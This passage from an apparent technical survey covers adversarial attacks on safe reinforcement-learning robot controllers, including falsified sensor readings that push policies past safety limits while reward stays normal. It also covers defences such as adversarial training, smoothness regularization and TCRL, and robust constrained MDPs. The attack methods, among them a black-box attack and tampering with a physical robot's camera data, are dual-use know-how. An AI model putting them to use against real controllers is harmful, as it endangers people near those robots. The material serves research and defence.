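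The Car-Run policies, for example, had a mean cost of 0.16 against a cost limit of 5. But a low cost does not guarantee a physical safety margin, because the car's cost is zero at any speed below the speed limit, whether 1% or 50% below. Reward pushes the car towards the speed limit, so a small error can still make a car with almost no cost exceed it.

### The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attackers

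Write ν for the attacker's rule, which turns each true state s into a false reading ν(s), and π∘ν for the behaviour that results when the policy acts on these readings. Liu and colleagues define two attackers:

$$\nu_{\text{MC}}=\arg\max_{\nu} V_c(\pi\circ\nu),\qquad \nu_{\text{MR}}=\arg\max_{\nu} V_r(\pi\circ\nu),\qquad \lVert\nu(s)-s\rVert\le\epsilon$$

The maximum-cost attacker directly tries to cause constraint violations. The maximum-reward attacker looks harmless because it pursues the same objective as ordinary training. Both are white-box attackers that use learned estimates of the future reward and cost of each action.

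The definition of temptation explains why more reward can do harm. If π is the best safe policy and the attack raises its return, then π∘ν earns more than any safe policy can, so it must break the limit. This argument requires that the attacker's budget be large enough to raise the return and that the policy be optimal. Suppose training in the corridor stopped at a policy that earns 85. An attack that raises the return to 89 may be harmless, because safe policies can earn that much. Only a return above 90.9 would prove that the robot breaks its limit.

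Liu and colleagues also argue that operators are unlikely to notice such an attack. Speed and distance to the goal are easy to measure, while many safety signals show nothing until a collision. Operators also usually set a minimum for task performance but no maximum, so a delivery robot that arrives early looks like a success, although a late one would trigger an alarm. Liu and colleagues therefore call an attack stealthy if the return does not fall. They acknowledge a stricter definition under which an unusual increase would also be suspicious.

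### Results on simulated robots

To test the attackers, Liu and colleagues trained policies with PPO-Lagrangian. This method combines the Lagrangian multiplier with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each policy update small. They used three simulated robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") in two tasks. The Run task rewards speed, as in Car-Run. The Circle task rewards moving around a circle that extends beyond the safe region, so a robot that follows the whole circle violates the constraint.

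Each result is an average over five training seeds with 50 episodes each. The max-norm budget was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. The table gives the mean cost per episode and, in the second column, the change in return under the maximum-reward attack.

| Task | Return, no attack → maximum reward | Cost, no attack | Random noise | Action difference | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
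|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 → 625 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 346 → 359 | 0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703 → 714 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 447 → 296 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 → 122 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 → 232 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

A Car-Run episode lasts 200 steps, so a cost of 184 means 0.92 violations per step. The return rose by only 11%. Return in this task mainly measures distance covered, so the attacked car probably drove about a tenth faster than usual. This small increase caused violations in most steps, which suggests that the car normally drove just under the speed limit.

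The results support the theory less well in the Circle tasks. The maximum-reward attack lowered the car's return by a third and the drone's by more than four fifths, so an operator would probably have noticed. In Drone-Circle, the action-difference attack caused a higher constraint cost than either of the new attacks.

A true maximum-cost attack causes at least as much cost as any other attack within the same budget. In Ant-Run, however, the maximum-reward attack caused a cost of 121 and the maximum-cost attack only 66, so the maximum-cost attack did not find the highest possible cost. Liu and colleagues suspect that which attack works better depends on the quality of the learned estimates. A safe policy rarely incurs any cost, so there are few examples from which to learn what causes it. A robot may therefore pass a maximum-cost test because the cost estimate was poor.

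Policies trained with three other algorithms were similarly vulnerable. In Car-Run, the maximum-cost attack raised the cost to 27 for FOCOPS, 23 for CVPO and between 42 and 168 for SAC-Lagrangian, depending on how much randomness the training encouraged. More randomness did not make the policies safer. The two policies with the highest returns before the attack, 561 and 545, also had the highest costs during it.

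The pattern also occurs in teams of agents. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies attacks that falsify some agents' observations while the other agents can still correct for the resulting mistakes. In a simulated hand-manipulation task, six agents trained with a Lagrangian method had zero cost, both without an attack and when three of them received random noise or the action-difference attack. An attack designed to maximize cost while accounting for the other agents' corrections raised the cost to 21, and the reward rose slightly from 619 to 627.

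Random noise did far more harm to a team trained with another algorithm. This team's cost was 66 before any attack, and noise on three agents raised it to 129, almost the same as the 130 under the targeted attack. Random noise may be enough to increase violations in a team that already breaks its limits often.

Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the predicted cost with the observed cost during operation, and raising an alarm when the reward looks normal but the cost rises. This could catch a maximum-reward attack, provided the monitor measures cost with sensors the attacker cannot reach.

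### How much harm the bounds allow

Liu and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the cost that an attacker can add. The bounds depend on how smooth the policy is. A policy has smoothness constant L if

$$D_{\text{TV}}\big[\pi(\cdot\,|\,s'),\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,s)\big]\le L\,\lVert s'-s\rVert$$

where the total variation distance D<sub>TV</sub> is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much two probability distributions differ. With L = 1 and a budget of 0.05, a false reading can change the robot's choice of action in at most 5% of cases.

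Suppose the attacker falsifies the reading in a single state s. The added cost is at most

$$2L\epsilon\Big(p_s C_m+\frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

Here C<sub>m</sub> is the largest possible cost of one step, and p<sub>s</sub> is the probability of entering an unsafe state in the next step under the most dangerous action. With C<sub>m</sub> = 1, p<sub>s</sub> = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1 × (0.1 + 99) ≈ 9.9. The discounted cost of a run can't exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so one false reading can add at most a tenth of the maximum.

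In this calculation, 99 is the cost of all later steps if every one were a violation, while p<sub>s</sub> contributes only 0.01. Liu and colleagues read the p<sub>s</sub> term as a reason for a policy to stay far from unsafe states. That is sensible, but doing so hardly changes the bound when γ is close to 1.

If the attacker falsifies every reading and the policy met its limit before the attack, the bound for a whole run is

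$$V_c(\pi\circ\nu)\le\kappa+2L\epsilon C_m\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big(\max_s p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

With the same numbers and a maximum p<sub>s</sub> of 0.1, the bound on the added cost is 0.1 × (100 + 1,980) × 99.1 ≈ 20,600. This is about 200 times the largest cost any policy can have, so the bound is too loose to be informative.

The bound exceeds the largest possible cost because the proof assumes the worst single-step damage in every state, then adds a term for the new states that the attacked robot visits. For γ near 1, the bound grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), while the largest possible cost grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Lowering γ to 0.9 still gives a bound of about 25, compared with a largest possible cost of 10. At γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the bound on the added cost is below 100 only if ε is less than about 0.0025, a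 twentieth of the budget in Car-Run.

Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because the added cost vanishes when L or ε is zero. For realistic values, it indicates that a smoother policy or a smaller budget leaves the attacker less room, but it does not provide a guarantee. Zhu and colleagues derive a single-step bound of the same form for teams, which grows with the square of the number of attacked agents. In their hand-manipulation task, the measured cost was 8, 11 and 21 for one, two and three attacked agents. The cost therefore rose about 2.6 times from one agent to three, while a quadratic increase would be ninefold.

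### Attacks based on recorded safe behaviour

The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attackers need access to the policy network and to value estimates, which a company can keep secret. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker with neither. This attacker had 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and could practise in a matching environment, but could not try out inputs on the policy before the attack. It still learned enough about the task from the recordings to steer the policy towards violations.

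In DroneRun, the mean cost rose from 0.00 to 256 in 300-step episodes at the largest budget, 0.20. The drone's return was 1,137 without an attack, but under attack it rose from 829 to 964 as the budget grew. Ranking the attacks by return alone would therefore make the most dangerous one look the mildest. In a driving simulator, the return fell only from 257 to 247, while the cost rose from 0.01 to 12, even though the controller included a speed filter after the policy.

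The attack caused more cost than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. At smaller budgets in DroneRun, noise caused more. With a budget of 0.10, for example, uniform noise caused a cost of 129 and the attack 66. Several CarRun policies that drove more slowly than the standard one were much harder to attack. They had no violations at budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker could use the policy network. At 0.20 their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the standard policy. The boundary argument predicts this, since a slower car has to speed up more to exceed the limit.

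Recordings of a different safe policy for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the target. Across 11 pairs of policies, the median ratio of the two resulting costs was 1.03. An operator therefore gains little by withholding a robot's logs if others have published recordings of the same task. Fan and colleagues also attacked policies trained to resist false readings, with mixed results.

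The attack was also tested on a small wheeled robot that drove around an indoor track with a camera. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 segments under attack, but in none of the 5 segments with random noise of the same size or the 20 segments without an attack. The attacker changed the compressed camera data inside the robot's software, along with its speed and turning-rate readings. This assumes that the attacker has broken into the perception system, which is a much stronger assumption than being able to put a lamp or a sticker in front of the camera.

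Maximum-cost searches were also weak on the physical robot. An attacker who had the policy's own cost estimate drove the robot off the track in only 3 of 10 segments. The estimate was nearly the same for every reading within the budget, and following it mostly made the robot slow down.

### Early termination and total cost

The total cost of an episode is the average number of violations per step times the number of steps, so an attack can raise the violation rate and still lower the total cost if it ends the episode early. Suppose one attack makes the corridor robot scrape the wall in 30 of 300 steps. Another makes it scrape the wall in 20 steps and then tip over at step 50, which ends the episode. The second attack has the lower total cost, 20 instead of 30, even though it made the robot scrape the wall in 40% of its steps instead of 10% and fall over.

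In Fan and colleagues' DroneCircle experiments, violations per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264 as the attack budget rose from 0.01 to 0.20, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Total cost peaked between those two budgets. It fell from 55 at a budget of 0.05 to 43 at 0.10, so the drone would seem safer under the stronger attack if judged by total cost alone.

They recommend reporting violations per step and the share of episodes that end early, as well as total violations. For the physical robot, they counted every step in which it could no longer drive as a violation. On this measure, the mean cost was 65% of a segment under attack, 8% with random noise and 9% without either. Early endings might also explain Liu and colleagues' odd Drone-Circle results, in which the maximum-cost attack cut the return from 707 to 153 but caused less total cost than the action-difference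 attack. A drone that crashes soon after take-off has little time to earn reward or accumulate violations.

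## Training policies to keep their constraints under attack

The policies attacked in the previous section had mostly trained on true readings. Researchers have tried two main ways to prepare a policy for false ones. In adversarial training, an attacker falsifies the readings while the policy learns. Smoothness regularization keeps the readings true during training, but penalizes the policy if a small change in them would change its action. The results of a 2022 comparison and a 2026 retest of the same policies differ on which method works better.

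### Adversarial training with a cost limit

Liu and colleagues apply the cost limit to the attacked policy π∘ν instead of the policy π alone:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; V_r(\pi\circ\nu)-\lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi\circ\nu)-\kappa\big)$$

For a fixed attacker, this is an ordinary constrained problem, because the false readings only change how the policy chooses its actions. Liu and colleagues prove that the usual Bellman updates still converge to the correct reward and cost values of the attacked policy. Each round of training has four steps:

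1. The robot completes a batch of runs under attack, and the simulator records the true reward and cost.
2. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy and the multiplier λ from these runs.
3. The attacker updates its estimates of the future reward and cost of each action. PPO doesn't need these estimates, so they are extra work.
4. The budget grows by a fixed amount until it reaches ε. With the full budget from the start, the attacker could keep the policy from exploring.

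In the corridor example, suppose false readings raise the cost of fast driving to 20 and that of steady driving from 0.5 to 2. Slow driving earns only 80, but its cost under attack is 0.8, below the threshold of 1. Slow driving has a higher Lagrangian score than steady driving once λ exceeds 10 / 1.2 ≈ 8.3. If λ starts at 2 and rises by 0.1 per batch, it passes that value after 64 batches. The robot then settles on about five slow batches for every steady one, with an average cost of 1 under attack and a return of 81.7. Without an attacker, it could have earned 90.9.

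The search for a false reading takes up to 200 gradient steps, which Liu and colleagues ran in under 10 milliseconds. Training one policy took between 4 hours and 7 days, depending on the task. On a physical robot, adversarial training would also mean deliberately provoking constraint violations. *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) calls this potentially "prohibitively dangerous" and proposes a method that learns from unattacked data instead.

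### What safety under the maximum-cost attacker proves

If a policy meets its limit under the maximum-cost attacker, it meets it under every attacker with the same budget:

$$V_c(\pi\circ\nu)\;\le\;V_c(\pi\circ\nu_{\text{MC}})\;\le\;\kappa\qquad\text{for every }\nu\text{ within the budget}$$

The first inequality holds by the definition of the maximum-cost attacker. Liu and colleagues also prove that an attacker gains nothing by choosing its false readings at random, so one fixed rule is enough. The argument requires the true maximum, but training uses an approximation that can fall short in several ways.

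The search follows a gradient from the true reading and can stop at a local peak. The gradient comes from a cost estimate, which is a neural network trained on few violations. By definition, this estimate is also the cost if all later readings are true. Suppose one false reading can move the corridor robot two centimetres closer to a wall 20 centimetres away. If later readings are true, the robot steers back, so the estimated cost of this nudge is zero. Ten nudges in a row would put the robot into the wall, but the search does not favour even the first, because its estimated cost is zero.

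In five of Liu and colleagues' six tasks, policies trained with the maximum-cost attacker stayed within the cost limit of 5 under that attack, with costs between 0.9 and 3.0. But they exceeded it under the maximum-reward attack with the same budget, with costs between 5.3 and 13.5. The maximum-cost attack therefore had not found the highest cost possible within that budget.

### Smoothness regularization

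The second approach comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). It is based on the state-adversarial MDP, an ordinary MDP with one addition: for each true state s, a set B<sub>ε</sub>(s) of readings that an adversary may show the policy. The training objective contains an extra penalty with a weight β:

$$\text{loss}(\pi)+\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{\tilde s\in B_\epsilon(s)}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,s)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,\tilde s)\big)\Big]$$

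The robot collects its runs with true readings. For each state it visited, the action-difference attack supplies a false reading, and the penalty pulls the robot's response to the false reading towards its response to the true one. Suppose the robot draws its steering angle from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If a false reading shifts the centre of the curve by 1 degree, the KL divergence is 1² / (2 × 2²) = 0.125. A shift of 4 degrees gives a divergence of 2, 16 times as much, so the penalty acts mainly on large changes.

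A bound on the loss of return motivates the penalty. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) correct a constant in the original bound and obtain

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\;\le\;\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^{\text{wc}})\big]$$

Here J is the expected return, π<sup>wc</sup> is the policy's behaviour under the worst attacker, and R<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward in a single step. With R<sub>max</sub> = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying the expectation is 20,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the attack changes the choice of action in less than 0.5% of cases on average. Like the earlier bounds on added cost, it is usually too loose to serve as a guarantee.

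The two methods can make a robot safe in different ways. The penalty reduces the robot's response to false readings, but it penalizes a turn towards the wall as much as a turn away from it and gives the robot no incentive to keep its distance. For example, a robot trained with the penalty might still drive 5 centimetres from the wall, but an attack that used to shift it by 8 centimetres would now shift it by 1. An adversarially trained robot might still shift by 8 centimetres, but have learned to drive 15 centimetres from the wall.

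### The 2022 comparison

Liu and colleagues trained both kinds of policy with the budgets they later used for testing. They also tried the penalty with their own attackers choosing the false readings. The table shows the results for Car-Circle with a budget of 0.05, again averaged over five training seeds.

| Training method | Return, no attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, maximum-cost attack | Cost, maximum-reward attack |
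|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 447 | 1.3 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Random noise | 430 | 0.1 | 70.9 | 95.2 |
| Penalty, action-difference attacker | 436 | 0.3 | 126.3 | 94.2 |
| Penalty, maximum-cost attacker | 439 | 0.3 | 91.1 | 87.6 |
| Adversarial training, maximum-cost attacker | 270 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Adversarial training, maximum-reward attacker | 275 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Adversarial training made the car much safer under attack but lowered its return by about 40%. The regularized policies lost almost all of their safety, though they kept nearly all of their return. Across the six tasks, training with the maximum-cost attacker lowered the return by between 10% (Car-Run) and 56% (Drone-Circle).

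Adversarial training need not reduce the return this much. With FOCOPS, another constrained algorithm, training with the maximum-reward attacker reduced the cost in Car-Circle from 31 to 1.6 under the maximum-cost attack. Without an attack, the return was 306, compared with 304 for the undefended policy. In Car-Run, regularization with the maximum-cost attacker gave a return of 552 and kept the cost at 3.3, while adversarial training reduced the cost to zero but earned only 506.

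Liu and colleagues' versions of the penalty sometimes stopped the robot from learning at all. In Ant-Circle, the policies trained with them both had a return below 1, compared with 187 for the undefended policy. According to the researchers, the maximum-reward attacker looks for false readings that lead to high-reward actions, and the penalty then pulls the policy's response to them towards a less rewarding action. This keeps the robot from exploring better behaviour. The maximum-cost attacker can have the same effect, since dangerous actions in these tasks often earn more reward.

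### The 2026 retest

Liu and colleagues released their trained policies with their code. Fan and colleagues attacked some of these policies with the method that learns from recorded safe behaviour, refitting its models for each policy. The table gives the mean cost over 50 episodes with a budget of 0.10. They left out the last policy for DroneRun because it earned almost no reward even without an attack.

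| Training method | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Adversarial training, maximum-cost attacker | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Adversarial training, maximum-reward attacker | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Penalty, action-difference attacker | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Penalty, maximum-cost attacker | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
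| Penalty, maximum-reward attacker | 31.3 | 13.8 | – |

These results reverse the 2022 ranking. Adversarial training gave little protection in CarCircle, while the best regularized policy had almost no violations there and none in DroneRun. But that policy's return in DroneRun without an attack was only 553, compared with 1,137 for the undefended policy.

One possible reason is that the attack was new to these policies. Adversarial training prepares a policy for the false readings that its training attacker finds, but the 2026 attack finds them differently, by predicting the next observation and scoring how unsafe it looks. The adversarially trained policies did much better under random noise, where their CarCircle cost was between 0.1 and 15, compared with 48 for the undefended policy. However, changing the attacker in the 2022 tests raised the cost to at most 13.5, so an unfamiliar attack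 may not explain costs of 65 or more.

The test budget of 0.10 was also larger than the training budgets that Liu and colleagues list, which are 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone. It is two and four times as large, respectively, if both papers measure ε on the same scale. Fan and colleagues apply ε to the raw observations, before any rescaling inside the policy. If the training budget applied to rescaled observations, the ratio would vary by sensor. Either way, a policy that is safe against the maximum-cost attacker at one budget is not guaranteed to be safe at a larger one.

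The regularized policies were trained with the same budgets, so the larger test budget alone doesn't explain why they did better. But it may affect the two kinds of protection differently. In the corridor example, doubling the budget might double both shifts. The smoothed robot would then move 2 centimetres and still miss a wall 5 centimetres away, while the adversarially trained robot would move 16 centimetres and exceed its 15-centimetre margin. Fan and colleagues also tested a budget of 0.05, which matches the listed training budget for the car, but they report costs only for 0.10. The costs at 0.05 could help separate the effect of the budget from that of the new attack.

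Chance could also have affected the ranking, because each entry in the 2026 table comes from a single trained policy and training results vary a great deal. In the 2022 Ant-Run task, for example, the penalty with the maximum-cost attacker gave a mean return of 383 with a standard deviation of 257. The DroneRun policy with zero cost may simply have been slow. Half the return suggests about half the speed, and a slow drone stays far below the speed limit whether or not its policy is smooth.

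The apparent harm from adversarial training in DroneRun is also doubtful, because the undefended policy's cost of 65.6 is far below its worst case. When Fan and colleagues computed the attack with gradients from the undefended policy itself, the cost rose to 267, which is higher than any entry in the table. The same change raised the cost of the best regularized policy in CarCircle from 0.8 to 7.5, which is still much lower than the undefended policy's 101 but exceeds the limit of 5 used in training.

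The 2022 results support adversarial training when attacks stay within the training budget and are similar to those used in training. The 2026 results suggest that this protection may not extend much further. The evidence that smoothness regularization is better at larger budgets is weaker, because it depends on a few individual policies.

### How to test a defence

These results suggest stating the budget in physical units or raw sensor values, and testing at the training budget as well as above it. A policy that is safe at 0.05 and fails at 0.10 is useful if real sensor errors never exceed 0.05, but a test at 0.10 alone would not show this.

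The attacks should be adaptive, that is, designed or trained for the particular policy and its defence. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers for each combination of method and task, using three kinds of learned attack with many different settings. This took about 1,380 processor-hours per combination. Earlier studies had used 30 to 216 attackers. Attacks that succeeded elsewhere are also worth including. Fan and colleagues tested nine adversarially trained policies. For three of them, attacks using recordings of undefended policies caused more cost at every budget than attacks using recordings of the target.

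The main result should be the highest cost that any attack caused, because weak attacks lower the average and can hide a failure. For the Drone-Run policy trained with the maximum-cost attacker, Liu and colleagues report an average cost of 2.75 across attacks, below the limit of 5, but the cost under the maximum-reward attack was 13.5.

Fan and colleagues recommend reporting return and early termination along with cost. A policy that has learned nothing can have no safety violations, like the Ant-Circle policies with returns below 1. Liu and colleagues therefore exclude any policy that earns less than 30% of the undefended policy's return. Early termination can also make the total cost misleadingly low.

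The number of episodes limits what a clean record can prove. If a policy violates its limit in a fraction p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in 50 of them is (1 − p)<sup>50</sup>. This chance is still 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 0.058$$

If a policy commits no violations in 50 episodes, its true violation rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence. Bringing that upper bound below 1% takes 299 episodes without a violation, and bringing it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. These figures apply to one policy and one attack, and running more episodes can't make up for a search that fails to find the worst reading.

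The same formula applies to training runs. If five independently trained policies all pass a test, up to 45% of training runs could still produce a policy that fails. If only one policy is trained and it passes, the limit is 95%, so testing a single policy gives little evidence about the training method.

### Perturbations linked over time

The usual norm ball lets an attacker jump from one extreme reading to the opposite one in a single step. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study attacks that build up gradually, such as a light that slowly gets brighter in a car's camera. If p<sub>t</sub> is the perturbation at step t, the change from one step to the next has its own limit:

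$$\lVert p_t-p_{t-1}\rVert\le\bar\epsilon_t,\qquad \bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\,\lVert p_{t-1}\rVert$$

The perturbation must also stay within the norm ball. With a starting limit of 0.01 on changes between steps, α = 0.1 and a budget of 0.05, an attacker needs four steps to reach the full budget. The limit on changes never shrinks, and if the attacker stays at full budget, the limit exceeds 0.10, the diameter of the ball, by step 21. Any perturbation in the ball can then follow any other, so the limit on changes no longer restricts the attacker.

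A time-linked attack is also an ordinary attack within the same perturbation ball, so a policy that is safe under the true maximum-cost attacker is safe here too. The experiments therefore test how well the usual search finds the maximum-cost attack. In Ball-Run, the rolling-ball version of Car-Run, the ordinary maximum-cost attack caused a cost of 10.6 on an undefended policy and the time-linked attack caused 242, so the ordinary search had missed most of the possible harm. In Car-Run, the ordinary attack caused a cost of 282 and the time-linked attack 31.

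TCRL, the defence in the paper, estimates the worst-case cost without training an attacker. It first computes Ω(s, π), the set of actions that the policy could choose in state s if the reading were anywhere in the ball. It then applies a modified Bellman equation:

$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in\Omega(s',\pi)}Q_c(s',a')\Big]$$

An ordinary cost estimate assumes that the policy will take its normal action in the next state s′. This one assumes that in s′ and at every later step, the policy will take the highest-cost action that a false reading could cause, so it can account for a long series of small nudges towards the wall. The equation doesn't restrict how false readings at different steps relate to each other, so in principle it covers every attack in the ball.

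The training loss printed in the paper has a minimum where this equation has a maximum. Suppose false readings could make the robot choose any of three steering angles, with future costs of 3, 0.5 and 0.2. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate cost, the maximum gives an estimate of 2.97, which is above a threshold of 1. The minimum gives about 0.2, so the same situation would count as safe during training.

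The proof in the appendix also uses a minimum, and it has a reward where the cost should be. A minimum would be correct in a worst-case estimate of reward, so the formulas may come from an earlier method for rewards. The proof that repeated updates converge works for either version, but the two versions converge to different values. The paper's pseudocode selects "the worst action", which fits the maximum, but it is unclear which version produced the results.

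TCRL also limits how strongly successive rewards correlate and how quickly their distribution changes, which is meant to make the rewards harder for an attacker to predict. The table compares TCRL with adversarial training against the maximum-cost attacker.

| Task | Attack | Cost, no defence | Cost, adversarial training | Cost, TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | Maximum cost | 76.4 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
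| | Time-linked | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | Maximum cost | 10.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| | Time-linked | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | Maximum cost | 25.6 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| | Time-linked | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Car-Run | Maximum cost | 282 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| | Time-linked | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

TCRL has the lowest cost under the time-linked attack in every task, and adversarial training has the lowest cost under the attack it trained on. TCRL's highest cost across all the attacks tested is lower than adversarial training's in the two ball tasks, but higher in the two car tasks. Removing the worst-case cost estimate from TCRL raised its cost under the time-linked attack in all four tasks, for example from 1.6 to 27.6 in Ball-Run. Removing the two limits on rewards lowered the return in every task. The cost dropped to zero in Ball-Circle and changed little in the other three tasks.

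The time-linked attack was probably too weak against TCRL. It is designed to lower the return and raise the cost, with a weight below 1 on cost. In Car-Run, TCRL's return rose from 760 to 900 under attack, while its cost rose by only 0.2. The attacker would have scored better on this objective by leaving the readings unchanged, which the rules allow. The same is true of the average results in the other three tasks. Xu, Yao and colleagues attribute the higher returns to TCRL's cautious strategy, but a successful attack could not have had this effect. The low costs under this attack are therefore weak evidence that TCRL is safe in the worst case.

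### Robustness as a constraint

Methods have also moved in the other direction, from safe reinforcement learning to robustness. In smoothness regularization, a designer normally chooses the penalty weight by trial and error and keeps it fixed. Andam and colleagues point out that this amounts to a Lagrangian method whose multiplier never changes. They make robustness an explicit constraint and let the multiplier adapt:

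$$\max_{\pi}J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\le\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$$

Here π<sub>k</sub> is the current policy and η is the share of its return that the designer will accept losing under attack. If the policy's return is 5,000 and η is 0.2, a loss of up to 1,000 is acceptable. The worst-case return is unknown, so the method replaces the gap on the left with an upper bound C(π) that it can estimate from ordinary runs. The multiplier then follows the same rule as for a cost limit, with C(π) − Δ as the violation.

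Bounds of this kind are very loose. In the earlier example with a factor of 20,000, a policy with a return of 100 and an η of 0.2 would have to keep the average change in its choice of actions below 0.1%. Andam and colleagues therefore rescale the gradients so that the constraint can't overwhelm the reward. They also estimate the largest reward from recent runs and leave out the terms for the change between successive policies. These steps made training stable, but the constraint no longer guarantees that the loss stays below Δ.

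They built three such methods from existing forms of regularization. The first uses the KL penalty alone. The second adds Radial, which trains against a pessimistic version of the policy that chooses good actions as rarely as the budget allows. The third builds on WocaR-RL, which favours actions with a high worst-case value, and requires that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next. The table shows the lowest return under three kinds of attack on simulated walking and running robots.

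| Regularization | Weight | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Fixed | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| | Learned | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| Radial and KL | Fixed | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| | Learned | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL and KL | Fixed | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| | Learned | 4,670 | 1,157 | 1,603 |

Learning the weight gave a higher return under the worst attack than fixing it in six of the nine comparisons, and the best method for each robot used a learned weight. The improvement was largest for the KL penalty in Walker2d, where the fixed-weight policy earned 6,129 without an attack but 401 under the worst one. In Hopper, however, learning the weight of the KL penalty lowered the return without an attack from 3,555 to 2,276 and did not improve the worst case. For each method, Andam and colleagues report the policy that did best under attack among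 several candidates, so a typical training run may do worse.

The designer still has to choose η. Under one of the attacks, the KL method in Walker2d scored 4,858 with η at 10% and 1,679 at 50%. A stricter tolerance did not always help. The Radial method in HalfCheetah scored 888 at 10% and 4,680 at 20%. But η is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, and 20% gave the most consistent results of the three values tested.

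All of these tests measure return, but limiting lost return does not limit harm. Under the maximum-reward attack in Car-Run, for example, the car lost no return but still broke its speed limit in most steps. A safety version would have to constrain the cost under attack. The same type of bound holds if the largest cost per step replaces the largest reward, but it would be just as loose, and Andam and colleagues did not test it.

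## Constraints that must hold under uncertain dynamics

Even when every sensor reading is correct, a robot's policy that meets its cost limit on a dry floor may exceed it on a wet one. A designer who can't tell which floor the robot will face can require the limit to hold on both. This produces a robust MDP with a cost limit, which is much harder to solve than either a robust MDP or a constrained MDP alone.

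### Uncertainty sets and rectangularity

The uncertainty set 𝒫 contains every transition function P that the designer considers possible. Most sets consist of an estimated model, called the nominal model, and all models within some distance of it. In an R-contamination set, for example, the nominal model applies with probability 1 − R at each step, and with probability R the robot can end up in any state.

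For arbitrary sets, even approximating a policy's worst-case return is NP-hard, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. This means that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Most researchers therefore assume that the set is rectangular. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature (the usual name for the imaginary opponent) chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state and action:

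$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a}$$

A choice in one place then never restricts the choices elsewhere, so the worst case can be found one state at a time with a modified Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\,|\,s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

In the earlier example with a slip probability between 1% and 3%, the minimum uses 3%.

Rectangular sets can be too pessimistic because they ignore connections between states. Suppose a leaking pipe has wet one of two patches of floor, but the designer doesn't know which. The robot slips with probability 10% on a wet patch and 1% on a dry one. If it crosses both, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 10.9%. A rectangular set that allows either patch to be wet also allows both to be wet, which raises the chance to 19%.

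A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately for each state but not for each action. Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) include a small decision problem that illustrates the difference. One action leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one, and the other action has these probabilities reversed. If p is unknown but the same for both actions, an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, nature can make both actions lead to the bad state, so tossing a coin doesn't help. This assumption is more pessimistic, but an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP always has an optimal policy that needs no randomness.

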